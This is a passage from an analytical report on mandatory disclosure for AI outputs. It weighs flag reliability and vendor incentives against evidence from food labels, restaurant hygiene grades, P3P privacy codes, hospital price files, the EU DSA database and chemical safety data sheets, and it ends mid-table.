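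To choose well, they would need to know how often mismatches are real errors and how much harm a delay would do. A large pharmacy chain might work this out, but a practice with three doctors will probably use whatever default its software vendor set. If the rule is "show a warning", a person still has to do the reading, and the accumulation problem returns. *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, a later chapter of *Full Disclosure*, similarly concludes that information technology can help at each step of the action cycle, but that disclosure policies remain subject to the same political and economic pressures.

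Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are much more optimistic. They propose an "AI risk manifest", a signed, machine-readable file that lists a system's version, intended use, test results, known limits and legal risk category. Regulators in different countries could read the same file and apply their own thresholds. Wasi and colleagues expect purchasing to spread the format faster than treaties could. They predict that large public buyers will start to require such disclosures within one to two years, that the main cloud providers will converge on one format within about three, and that standards bodies may ratify it within four to five.

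Their invented examples show which fields software could use. The manifest for a tool that ranks job applicants lists a fairness ratio of 0.82 between age groups and a threshold of 0.80, so a program only has to compare two numbers. The manifest for a healthcare triage tool states a limitation in English, "not validated for pediatric patients". To stop staff from using the tool on a child, a program would have to interpret that phrase, or the standard would have to replace it with a coded age range. Like model cards, both manifests describe a whole system rather than a single output.

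Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that a signature does not show that a test was fair. They want independent auditors to rerun tests on the same data, and certifiers to withdraw certificates when performance in use falls short of the certified figures. These measures would supply much of the verification that unravelling requires. But their position paper does not test whether buyers or regulators would decide differently with a manifest than without one.

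### When a flag is worth acting on

Even an honest flag with a clear meaning can be wrong most of the time. Suppose 1% of outputs are harmful, and an automatic check flags 90% of the harmful ones and, by mistake, 5% of the sound ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged output is harmful:

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.154

Out of 100,000 outputs, the check flags 900 harmful ones and 4,950 sound ones, so only about 15% of flags are right. Sound outputs outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 5% of them produces more false flags than correct ones. If errors occur independently, a doctor who follows up ten flags has a 19% chance of finding that all ten are false. A doctor who has that experience may reasonably start to ignore flags.

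Yet the flag is useful, because a flagged letter has a 15% probability of harm, compared with 1% for letters overall. If a check always finds the error, it is worth making when the probability of harm times the loss from a missed error exceeds the burden of the check. With no flagging system, the loss would have to be more than 100 times the burden to justify checking any letter. With one, the threshold is 6.5 times for a flagged letter and about 940 times for an unflagged letter. So if the loss is 50 times the burden, the doctor should check only the flagged letters. If it is only five times the burden, even the flagged letters are not worth checking.

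A flag with a different threshold or more than one level gives a different result. The first row below shows the original flag, and the other rows use invented error rates.

| Flag, per 100,000 outputs | Harmful outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Stricter threshold | 600 | 495 | 55% |
| Looser threshold | 990 | 29,700 | 3% |
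| Two levels: high | 600 | 495 | 55% |
| Two levels: low | 300 | 4,455 | 6% |

The stricter threshold makes each flag much more likely to be correct but leaves 400 harmful outputs unflagged instead of 100. Using two flag levels avoids that trade-off. Staff with time for about 1,100 checks would find 600 harmful outputs by checking the outputs with a high flag, but only about 170 by picking at random among the original flags. These levels show how likely an error is, but a separate level for severity would also help, because a 6% chance of a tenfold overdose deserves a check more than a 55% chance of a misspelt street name.

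How often a flag is right also depends on how common harm is. Physicians in the Stanford pilot saw some potential for harm in 12 of 100 drafts, and at that rate the original flag would be right 71% of the time. If a better model cut harmful outputs to 0.1%, the same flag would be right less than 2% of the time. A vendor that improves its model but not the check will therefore make its flags less credible.

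### How incentives shape the content

The company that sets the threshold may not want the one that suits readers best. If it faces lawsuits over harmful outputs it failed to flag, while doctors have to deal with the false alarms, it will prefer the looser threshold, which reduces unflagged harmful outputs from 100 to 10 but adds 24,750 false alarms. Ben-Shahar and Schneider expect the same of written warnings. When a mandate is vague, companies that fear enforcement protect themselves by disclosing too much. They list 26 possible side effects of a drug, ask which ones a doctor should mention, and then reveal that the drug is aspirin. Warnings about trivial risks use up attention that readers need for serious ones.

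Where a format requires a value but nobody checks it, companies are tempted to enter something harmless and vague, such as an automatic "yes" in the human-review field. "Unknown" is useful when it is honest, but it is also the easiest answer for a company that would rather not find out. If receiving software blocks certain values, companies also have a reason to enter whatever gets through, as some websites did with machine-readable privacy codes.

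Vague words cause misunderstandings even when nobody is evasive. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite research on EU guidelines that defined a "common" side effect as one affecting 1–10% of people taking a medicine. Patients took the word to mean about 45%, and doctors about 25%. Software would apply the official range correctly if the format includes one. In the job-applicant manifest, Wasi and colleagues rate one privacy risk as "medium" without giving a range, so two programs could treat the same value differently.

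### Predictions

These arguments lead to predictions that evidence from older disclosures and from AI can test:

1. Without a mandate, providers will disclose selectively and few readers will hold the gaps against them. Unravelling deserves more credit if readers turn out to distrust items with missing disclosures, or if providers with mediocre results publish them anyway.
2. A short fact shown at the moment of decision will change more choices than a long document. If even short, well-placed facts have no measurable effect, the strong form of Ben-Shahar's critique is right.
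3. Some producers will improve their products although few buyers read the disclosure.
4. Software will act reliably on fields for which someone has written a rule, and organisations will collect the other fields without using them. Software bills of materials are a good test, because their main readers are programs.
5. People will respond to fewer flags as the share of false alarms rises, and will respond more often to the high level of a graded flag than to a single flag with many false alarms.
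6. Warnings will multiply where companies face penalties for leaving something out but none for excess. Vague or false values will be common wherever nobody checks them.
7. Version numbers and output identifiers will help investigators even if everyday readers ignore them. Evidence that investigators had such data and still had to reconstruct events from other records would count against this.

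## Evaluations of mandatory disclosure in other fields

Food labelling offers the largest test of two of these predictions. The first is that showing people a short fact when they are deciding changes what they choose. The second is that producers improve their products even when few buyers read the label.

### Food labels

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan et al., 2019) pooled 60 intervention studies from 11 countries, with two million observations in total. Most of the studies measured what people bought, ordered or ate, and a few measured what manufacturers put into their products.

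| Outcome | Change with labelling | 95% confidence interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy intake | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
| Total fat intake | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Other unhealthy choices | −13.0% | −25.7% to −0.2% | 16 |
| Vegetable consumption | +13.5% | +2.4% to +24.6% | 5 |
| Sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |
| Artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |

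The first four rows cover changes in buyers' behavior, and the last two cover changes manufacturers made. The trans fat result rests on only three estimates, but even the smallest reduction in its interval, 37.5%, is well above the best estimate for any change in buyers' behavior. People who never looked at a label ate less trans fat because companies had taken it out. Labels may not be the only cause, since manufacturers also faced pressure from health campaigns and, in some places, legal limits.

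A more recent review found a smaller response among buyers. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) compared calorie labels with no calorie labels and based its main estimates on randomised studies. In 16 such studies, with 9,850 participants, people who saw the labels chose 1.8% fewer kilocalories, or 11 fewer for a 600-kilocalorie meal. Clarke and colleagues are confident in that figure but much less confident that people also ate 5.9% less, because that estimate comes from eight studies, most of them short and in laboratories. The 5.9% estimate is close to the 6.6% in the older review, so the two reviews do not really contradict each other.

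Labels that include a judgement seem to do better than bare numbers. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* combined 134 studies in a network meta-analysis, which can rank treatments even if no single study compared them all. Traffic-light colours multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 1.5, and warnings about specific nutrients multiplied them by 3.6. If 30% of shoppers would choose the healthier product without a label, about 39% would with traffic lights and 61% with nutrient warnings. Choosing the better of two products in a study is easier than changing a diet, so these figures probably overstate the effect on what people eat over a year. Shangguan and colleagues found no significant difference between label types, but their search ended in 2014, before Chile introduced its warning labels.

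Chile's law, which took effect in 2016, requires a black octagon on the front of any package that exceeds set limits for sugar, sodium, saturated fat or calories. In *Immediate Beverage Reformulation and Sustained Consumer Behavior Change*, Sehgal, Ng and colleagues (2026) followed the drinks purchases of more than 2,800 urban households from January 2015 to June 2019 and matched each drink to its recipe in that period. This let them separate manufacturers' responses from buyers'. A drop in the sugar a family buys counts as reformulation if they keep buying the same cola and its maker cuts the sugar, as switching if they change to a drink with less sugar, and as volume if they buy less.

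Sugar from drinks fell from 17.1 grams per person per day before the law to 13.2 in its first two years and 11.2 in the third, when the limits became stricter. In the first two years, reformulation accounted for 1.1 grams of the fall and lower volume for 1.2. In the third, reformulation accounted for only 0.3 grams, switching for 1.1 and lower volume for 0.8. Most high-sugar drinks kept the same recipe throughout, but changes to a few popular products had a large effect on total sugar. Buyers were still responding in the third year, when the octagons might have become too familiar to notice.

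Sehgal and colleagues had no comparison group without the law, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. Chile also restricted advertising to children and banned the sale of products above the limits in schools, and the study cannot separate the effects of those measures from the effects of the octagonal labels. The best evidence on health also covers the whole package of measures, so how much the labels contributed is unknown. *The impact of Chile's multipronged food labelling and advertising law* (Paraje, Valdés and colleagues, 2026) compared cohorts of young children with different exposure to the law's first phase. Girls who had lived under it were 2.9% less likely to be overweight and boys 2.4% less likely, according to the research group's summary, *Chile curbing children's weight gain with food labels and marketing limits* (Global Food Research Program).

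Manufacturers made similar recipe changes after Mexico introduced warning labels. *Product reformulation in non-alcoholic beverages and foods* found 0.7 grams less added sugar per 100 millilitres in sweetened drinks. There is less evidence on manufacturers elsewhere. Of the 39 articles covered by *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, 21 concerned Australia and New Zealand.

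Manufacturers also respond to the exact position of a cut-off. Sehgal and colleagues cite research in which Chilean products clustered just below the cut-offs, and other research in which companies replaced sugar with sweeteners. An AI vendor whose product gets a visible warning above a 2% error rate would have good reason to lower the rate to 1.9% and no further.

Food labels are only partly comparable to disclosures on AI outputs. Every bottle of a given drink contains the same amount of sugar, which a laboratory can measure cheaply, so the label is more like a model card than a disclosure on a single AI-generated discharge note.

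### The dispute over restaurant grades

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades owe much of their reputation as a successful disclosure to one study. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) examined what happened when the county introduced the grades in January 1998, two months after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens.

Jin and Leslie studied restaurant hygiene grade cards using inspection results, tax records of restaurants' revenue, and hospital admissions. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's score had no effect on its revenue; afterwards, restaurants with an A earned 5% more on average than those with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. Jin and Leslie used this fall to show that kitchens really had become cleaner, since scores might also have risen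 because inspectors became more lenient once a low score could cost an owner money.

The 20% came from comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California. The basic idea was to measure how much more foodborne admissions fell in Los Angeles than elsewhere, then subtract the same comparison for digestive illnesses that do not come from food:

effect = (foodborne change in LA − foodborne change elsewhere) − (other digestive change in LA − other digestive change elsewhere)

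This calculation gives the effect of the grades only if nothing else reduced foodborne illness in Los Angeles more than elsewhere. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that the end of a large salmonella outbreak had done so. The outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs from a single ranch, struck Southern California, largely spared the north, and peaked around 1994. The original hospital data began in 1995, so they captured the recovery but not the outbreak.

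Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data to cover 1983–2009 and collected reports of salmonella going back to 1964. Neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, had almost the same history as Los Angeles:

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
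| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

They then ran a placebo test, applying the original statistical model to the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, though none had. The estimated effect was still a 24–27% drop in foodborne admissions, the same range as for Los Angeles.

Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply* that illness had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but agreed that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant. They suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread to neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) found this implausible in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*.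 The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the decline had begun four years before grading began. The supposed effect also appeared everywhere at full strength in the first quarter of 1998, when inspectors had not yet reached most restaurants.

The re-analysis is convincing, but it does not prove that the grades had no effect on health. Los Angeles averaged only 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella in the late 1990s, too few to reveal a modest improvement. Ho and colleagues, who started their work while planning a randomised trial of grading in Seattle, found that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect in hospital data. By then, nearly 30 jurisdictions had adopted grading since the original study, and officials or commentators had cited its illness finding in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

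Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. But without the fall in illness, leniency by inspectors is again a plausible explanation for the higher scores. *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, gives reason to suspect this. The Transparency Policy Project summarises its main findings as grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Similarly, if an AI vendor reported fewer failed checks after a disclosure rule came in, its outputs might be better or the checks might be easier to pass.

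The evidence that diners respond is stronger. In San Francisco, researchers worked with the review site Yelp to put hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that purchase intentions for restaurants with low scores fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores. The researchers then added an alert only to the pages of restaurants with poor conditions, and purchase intentions fell by another 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to receive a second. The study measured purchase intentions rather than meals eaten, but the results support showing a rare, specific warning where people are already choosing.

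### P3P: when browsers read the disclosure

A browser applies the same rule to every disclosure it receives, whereas shoppers and diners can ignore disclosures. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2002, let websites state their privacy practices in code. Along with a cookie (a small file stored in the visitor's browser), a site could send a compact policy, which was a short version written as a string of three- and four-character tokens. For example, "TEL" meant that the site used data for telemarketing, and "NID" meant that it collected nothing that identified the user.

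Microsoft's Internet Explorer used these tokens to decide which cookies to accept. Its default setting was strictest with third-party cookies, which come from a company other than the one whose site the user is visiting and which advertisers use to follow people around the web. The browser looked for combinations of tokens that admitted to using personal data without offering the user a choice. It ignored tokens it did not recognise, and it did not check whether required tokens were missing or whether the tokens contradicted one another. The results for third-party cookies were perverse:

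| What the site sent with the cookie | What the browser did by default |
|---|---|
| No compact policy | Blocked the cookie |
| An honest policy admitting unwelcome practices | Blocked the cookie |
| A meaningless policy, such as one invented token | Accepted the cookie |
| A well-formed but false policy | Accepted the cookie |

A company that published an honest policy, or none at all, risked having its cookies blocked, which could break parts of its site or cut off data it used commercially. It could avoid this by adding a false policy, which took one line of text.

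In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and wrote software to find invalid tokens, missing tokens and contradictions. They found at least one of these errors in 11,176 policies, or 34%. Internet Explorer would have accepted about 98% of the faulty policies under its default settings.

Some mistakes looked innocent, such as "TIA" for "TAI", but others did not. Amazon's policy consisted of a single invented token, "AMZN". Facebook's policy in 2009 was "HONK". By 2010 Facebook had replaced it with two valid tokens that covered only how it would resolve disputes, not what data it collected.

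Many site owners had copied their policies from advice pages. One three-token policy appeared 2,756 times, and Leon and colleagues traced it to Microsoft's support website. Microsoft, whose browser enforced the system, recommended the policy as a workaround for developers whose pages the browser mistakenly treated as third-party content. The policy omitted required information, but the browser still accepted the cookie.

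An even more common policy, which appeared 4,360 times, came from a technical blog that promised it would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting". The software found no errors in it. Leon and colleagues manually checked 30 of the sites that used it. Half had no human-readable privacy policy, and none of the policies at the other half properly matched the code. No format check would have caught these sites, because the code's format was valid and only its content was wrong.

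Privacy seals did not help much either. Of the 391 sites that had a seal from the certification company TRUSTe and used compact policies, 134 (again 34%) had errors in those policies. Leon and colleagues concluded that TRUSTe was apparently not reviewing the codes when it issued its seals.

The 34% counts faulty policies, whether or not the faults were deliberate. Leon and colleagues had to infer motives, and their best evidence is that only 10% of sites with faulty compact policies had the full policy that P3P also required, compared with 27% of the others. The sample came mostly from the records of a privacy search engine rather than a random selection of websites, and six domains, each hosting many sites, produced nearly 40% of the faulty policies. Counted by domain, the error rate was 24%. However, the software could not compare a policy with what a site actually did, so the number of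 misleading policies was probably higher than the error count.

The trick was openly discussed. In a message to a P3P mailing list, Cranor (2002) criticised a proposal to send a policy that would pass the browser's filter, with an extra token that amounted to "just kidding". She warned that many people thought US regulators would consider this deceptive. Regulators from several countries had agreed that year that a P3P policy was legally binding. But by 2010, according to Leon and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission had not acted against any company over a deceptive machine-readable policy.

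P3P is the closest of these cases to an AI disclosure that other software acts on. In both, the company writes its own disclosure and benefits if it is favourable, and the receiving program reads only the coded disclosure.

### Hospital price files

Since 2021, US hospitals have had to publish a machine-readable file of their standard charges for every item and service. According to America's Essential Hospitals, a hospital association, they must also present prices in a consumer-friendly form for services that patients can shop for. The machine-readable file is therefore mainly for software and analysts.

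The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, has had to change the format to make the data more useful. Hospitals previously reported an estimated "allowed amount", the total a hospital could expect to receive for a service from an insurer and patient together. CMS's *Hospital Price Transparency* (2026) states that new data elements replaced this estimate in January 2026. Hospitals must now report the median allowed amount, the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the number of payments used to calculate them (Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health, *Hospital Price Transparency*).

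Suppose a hospital reports a median of $1,800 for a scan, with a 10th percentile of $900, a 90th percentile of $4,200 and a count of 12. An employer comparing hospitals can see that the price varies widely and that the figures are based on very few payments, which a single estimate of $1,800 would not show. Software can also reject a file in which the 10th percentile is higher than the median, but it cannot tell whether a plausible number is true. For that, CMS relies partly on a senior official at each hospital, who must attest that the file is accurate and complete.

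CMS began enforcing the new requirements on 1 April 2026. By early June it had sent 519 noncompliance letters to hospitals in every state except Alaska, according to ASP RCM Solutions' *Audit and Enforcement Brief* (2026). The company, which sells billing services to hospitals, adds that CMS was auditing the contents of the files as well as checking that they existed. Calculating a compliance rate would also require knowing how many hospitals CMS examined and how it chose them. The files as a whole may be better than the letters suggest if CMS started with hospitals it suspected, or worse if it checked mainly for missing fields.

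Penalties have been much rarer. Forvis Mazars (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, counted only one between 1 April and 11 June and took this as a sign that many hospitals were working with CMS to correct their files. That interpretation is reasonable, since ten weeks is a short time and CMS normally starts with a warning and a plan for corrections. But a hospital that expects a warning before any fine has little reason to correct a file before CMS reviews it.

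The fines range from $300 to $5,500 a day, according to the consulting firm RSM (2026). At the top rate, a large hospital would pay about $2 million over a full year. Hospitals can now get a fine reduced by giving up their right to a hearing.

RSM advises hospital executives to compare their own contracts with the prices that others publish, and to use the comparison when negotiating with insurers. This is a strong reason to read the files, but it may not help patients. Publishing prices could narrow the differences between hospitals without reducing the average, because hospitals that find they charge less than their neighbours can ask for more, while insurers that find they are overpaying can ask to pay less.

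Enforcement figures do not show whether prices have fallen. The requirement took effect for hospitals nationwide at the same time, so researchers have no obvious comparison group of unaffected hospitals. They could compare hospitals that published usable files early with those that published them late, but these groups may differ in other ways, such as size and finances.

Many AI disclosures would be in a similar position if regulators required them. An auditor can at least check a hospital's figures against its payment records, but would find it harder to check an AI vendor's entry for "known limits".

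### The Digital Services Act Transparency Database

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to disclosure for every output. Whenever an online platform removes a post, restricts its reach or suspends an account, it must give a statement of reasons. Platforms also send these statements to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Earlier transparency reports gave only totals over six months or more, as *Automated Transparency* (2024) points out, so outsiders had little information about individual decisions.

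*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examines 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted in the database's first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. That is too many for people to read individually, so the database is useful only if its fixed fields contain enough information for software to analyse.

The same study found that platforms followed the database's structure only in part and left optional fields unused, partly because its categories did not always suit what they needed to report. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), an analysis of 156 million statements from two months, found that one of the main reasons platforms gave was that content fell outside the scope of their service, which reveals little about what was wrong with a post.

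*Automated Transparency* analyzed 131 million statements submitted in November 2023 and similarly found that the database brought some gains, but that its structure left platforms wide discretion over how much to reveal. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) uses large language models to connect the database's categories with the platforms' terms and conditions, which suggests that the categories alone are still too coarse to show which rule a platform applied.

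Researchers can check the records to some extent because the DSA also requires platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation. *The DSA Transparency Database* compared the two and found a considerable share of the data inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies in X's data. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) applies a consistency test to Instagram's data. If two figures don't match, at least one is wrong or the platform counted different things, but researchers can't tell which from the comparison alone. They also can't detect an error this way if the platform makes it in both places. The database does not contain the posts themselves, so researchers cannot use it to judge whether a platform was right to remove them.

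Differences between platforms are hard to interpret. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* found that TikTok reported more than 350 times as many moderation decisions per user as X. TikTok may have moderated far more content, had more content that broke its rules, or recorded small actions that X did not report. In November 2024 the European Commission set common templates for the platforms' separate transparency reports, which should make some comparisons easier.

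These early studies cover the database's first months, when platforms were still building their reporting systems. They evaluate the data but do not test whether publishing the statements led platforms to moderate more accurately. The most relevant finding for AI disclosures is that an auditor can be unable to answer basic questions even with hundreds of millions of records submitted on time, because the useful fields are optional or the available categories are vague.

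### User, check and penalty

The cases differ in whether anyone has a reason to act on the disclosure, whether anyone checks its accuracy, and whether false entries carry a penalty.

| Case | User with a reason to act | Check on accuracy | Penalty for false entries | Best-supported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food labels | Shoppers, at the moment of choice | Laboratories can test the product | Yes, under food law | Small changes by buyers; sometimes large changes to recipes |
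| Restaurant grades | Diners, at the door or online | Public inspectors set the grade, but not always consistently | Restaurants do not write the grade | Diners respond; fewer illnesses unproven |
| P3P | Browsers, automatically | None beyond a search for unwelcome tokens | Possible in law, unused by the main US regulator by 2010 | Widespread false or empty entries |
| Hospital price files | Insurers, hospitals and analysts | CMS reviews and a signed attestation | Daily fines, rarely imposed in spring 2026 | Files and corrections; effect on prices unknown |
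| DSA database | Researchers and regulators | Comparison with platforms' own reports | Fines possible under the DSA | Huge volume, inconsistent and often vague |

Five cases that differ in so many other ways are too few to isolate the effect of each feature. P3P does show that disclosure can fail even when its reader reliably acts on it. Browsers read and acted on every policy, a consistency no food label can achieve, and this gave sites a reason to write false ones. Amazon would have had no reason to send "AMZN" if nobody had used the codes to block cookies. The DSA database has the opposite weakness, because platforms rarely lose anything by choosing a vague category or gain anything by choosing a precise one.

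Regulators can penalise a false disclosure only if someone checks it. US regulators could have treated a false P3P policy as deception, but only after comparing the code with the site's behaviour, which Leon and colleagues found too slow to do for thousands of sites. Food regulators have an easier job because they can test a bottle's contents without the manufacturer's help. Restaurants can't falsify their grades because inspectors assign them, but the grades then depend on the inspector.

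The pharmacy software that imports the discharge note's medication list could easily repeat Internet Explorer's mistake. If it held prescriptions only when the entry for the medication check was missing or reported a mismatch, vendors would soon learn to send some other value. Treating unrecognised entries as missing would prevent this. But a vendor could still write "no mismatch" without running the check, so someone would still have to compare the medications in a sample of notes with the patients' records.

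## Inspections and comprehension studies of safety data sheets

Since the 1980s, researchers and inspectors have checked samples of chemical safety data sheets against independent evidence. As with most AI disclosures, the company that sells the product writes the sheet. But the sheets have had a legal basis, professional readers and regular inspections for decades.

### What a sheet contains and who uses it

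A sheet has 16 sections in a fixed order:

| Sections | Content |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Product, supplier and intended uses; hazards; ingredients |
| 4–6 | First aid; firefighting; spills |
| 7–8 | Handling and storage; exposure limits and protective equipment |
| 9–11 | Physical and chemical properties; stability; toxic effects |
| 12–15 | Environmental effects; disposal; transport; regulations |
| 16 | Other information |

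The United Nations adopted this layout in 2002 as part of a global system for classifying and labelling chemicals. According to *Hazard Communication in the 21st Century Workplace* (2004), a review by the US workplace safety agency OSHA, the American rules covered about 650,000 hazardous products and more than 30 million workers.

The manufacturer or importer writes the sheet. Large manufacturers often employ specialists for this, while small ones may hire a consultant or do it themselves. OSHA set no qualifications for authors, and considered this disparity a significant reason why sheets varied in quality. EU law does require a competent author. Suppliers must also provide the sheet free of charge in the country's official language and send updates to everyone who received the product in the previous 12 months, according to *La centralità della SDS nella valutazione preliminare del rischio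 chimico* (Marcello, 2025), a presentation from Italy's national health institute.

The main readers of safety data sheets are safety officers, physicians and emergency crews rather than the workers who handle the chemicals. OSHA's rules combine the sheet with a container label and training. For a drum of solvent, the label is a reminder that the contents can catch fire, workers learn in training what to do about it, and the safety officer uses the sheet to choose gloves that resist the solvent. OSHA kept labels brief because the more a label contains, the less likely people are to read it.

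Safety data sheets were once commonly two pages long, but by 2004 most had at least four. OSHA's rules required more health information, and OSHA thought manufacturers' fear of being sued for failing to warn also affected the sheets' length and complexity. This fits the prediction that warnings multiply when companies are penalized for omitting them but not for including too many.

### How accurate the sheets are

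An occupational physician and an industrial hygienist compared 150 US sheets with standard reference works for *Assessment of the accuracy of material safety data sheets* (Kolp, Williams and Burtan, 1995). OSHA, which commissioned the work, reports that 76% of the sheets gave complete and correct first aid advice, 47% listed the right protective equipment, 47% included all relevant exposure limits and 37% described health effects accurately. Only 11% were accurate in all four areas. If errors in the four areas were unrelated, the figure would have been about 6% (0.76 × 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.37), so accurate entries tended to appear together, as one would expect if some suppliers had more expertise or took more care than others.

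Many of the other 89% were partly accurate, and the reviewers rated only 10% of the sheets as inaccurate overall. However, the reviewers started from each sheet's list of ingredients, so they could have missed hazards from an ingredient that the supplier left out. *Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets* (Nicol and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 24 studies, some of which used laboratory analysis. Most of the studies on accuracy found sheets that omitted chemicals in the product, including some known to cause cancer or serious allergic reactions.

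Error rates also depend on how strict the reviewer is. In another study for OSHA, nearly all of 56 sheets had at least minor errors in their first aid advice, and sheets often suggested making a patient vomit when this could be harmful. A third study examined sheets from 30 manufacturers of toluene diisocyanate, a chemical that causes asthma, and found that only half mentioned asthma. OSHA objected that some of the others warned of "respiratory sensitization", which satisfied the rules. If the sheets had used a code for this hazard, reviewers could have settled which ones covered it, but they still would not have known whether workers would understand the warning.

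The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) coordinated a much larger check, REF-11, in 2023. Inspectors in 28 countries examined 2,528 sheets, of which 63% came from small and medium-sized companies, according to Marcello. Suppliers had provided the sheet as required in 96% of cases, but inspectors recorded 35% as non-compliant, including cases where the sheet was missing. They found that 13% lacked required parts and 27% had incorrect or implausible content.

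Many of the failures involved requirements introduced in 2023. Of the sheets that should have described nano-sized forms of a chemical, 67% did so inadequately or not at all, and 48% of those that should have covered hormone-disrupting properties did not. Inspectors also found familiar faults, such as wrong hazard classifications, missing exposure limits and too little detail about gloves. The faults differ greatly in importance. A missing product code may delay a poison centre, but a wrong classification can mislead everyone who relies on the sheet.

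ECHA sees progress since earlier projects, which found non-compliance rates of 48% about 20 years before and 52% in 2011–12, but cautions that the projects checked different things. The rate can depend heavily on what is checked. A 2020 conference poster by Squelch and Sumner, of the testing company UL, gives a rate of 17% for a project that checked only format and language, and 33% of 3,134 sheets for a later project. So compliance may have improved since 2012, but there is little sign that it has improved since the 33% result. None of these rates is comparable with the 11% from Kolp and colleagues, because the European inspectors looked mainly for missing information and did not check every entry against reference works.

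Suppliers can't blame all the errors on gaps in scientific knowledge. BlueGreen Alliance's *New Analysis Finds 30% of Chemical Safety Data Sheets Tested Include Inaccurate Hazard Warnings* covers more than 650 sheets that the campaign group checked with Clearya, a company that screens products for hazardous chemicals. According to *The Study*, the group chose chemicals that at least three authoritative bodies had linked to the same hazards, such as cancer or reproductive harm, so the evidence was available to any supplier who looked for it.

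### Who understands and consults them

OSHA also commissioned a test in which 91 workers each answered questions on four safety data sheets. On average, they understood about two-thirds of the health and safety information. They did best with simple instructions, such as what to do in a fire, and struggled more with effects on particular organs and with telling immediate effects from long-term ones. Trained native English speakers at a large research laboratory also failed to understand about a third of the information.

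Eighteen of the 91 workers also took a test on an International Chemical Safety Card, a shorter document that experts compile from standard phrases. Their average score on the card was 6% to 23% higher than the scores on the four sheets. The group was small, and the result does not show whether the cards helped because they were shorter or because they were more standardised. These tests predate the UN layout, so they may understate how well workers understand current sheets.

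*OSHA Action Needed to Improve Compliance With Hazard Communication Standard* (1991), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, drew on a survey of employers. Of those who received safety data sheets, 55% considered all or almost all of them too technical for the typical employee. About 29% of small employers had little or no awareness of OSHA's rules, compared with 2% of large ones. Small companies are also less likely to have a safety officer who could explain a sheet to the staff.

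Nicol and colleagues found low awareness and use of safety data sheets in the workplaces studied. But specialists do use sheets for particular decisions. OSHA describes employers comparing sheets before buying a chemical to choose the least hazardous product. Marcello reports that, in a 2017 EU inspection project, companies that revised their workplace risk assessments did so mainly because a hazard classification had changed on an updated sheet. This is good evidence that a disclosure can lead to action when the reader already has a task that calls for it. The four poison centres in an OSHA-commissioned survey, however, generally relied on sheets only for the list of ingredients, and often found even that incomplete.

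### Whether sheets prevent injuries

The evidence on injuries is much weaker than the evidence on accuracy. *Hazard Communication*, a review for OSHA by Sattler, Lippy and Jordan (1997), called research on the effectiveness of workplace labels, sheets and training "surprisingly sparse". The 24 studies that Nicol and colleagues reviewed covered accuracy, awareness and use, and comprehension, none of which is a measure of injuries.

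OSHA's most persuasive argument is that when a safety data sheet leads a factory to switch to a safer solvent, the switch prevents exposure even if no worker reads the sheet. OSHA cites surveys in which employers use the sheets to choose safer chemicals, but such surveys cannot show how many injuries the switches prevented.

It is also difficult to separate the effect of the sheet from that of labels and training. US law introduced all three together, so comparing injuries before and after would measure their combined effect. They also affect one another. Sattler and colleagues report that telling people once what a warning symbol means can greatly improve their understanding of it, so how well a label works may depend on whether the company trains its staff. To isolate the sheet's effect, researchers could send corrected sheets to some workplaces while leaving labels and training unchanged,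 or compare workplaces that received an important update early with those that received it late.

Accident investigations cannot give an injury rate, but they do show how a sheet can fail. OSHA's review includes these cases:

| Accident | The sheet | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dimethylmercury spill in a university laboratory, one death | Recommended latex gloves | The researcher wore them, but the chemical passes through latex almost instantly |
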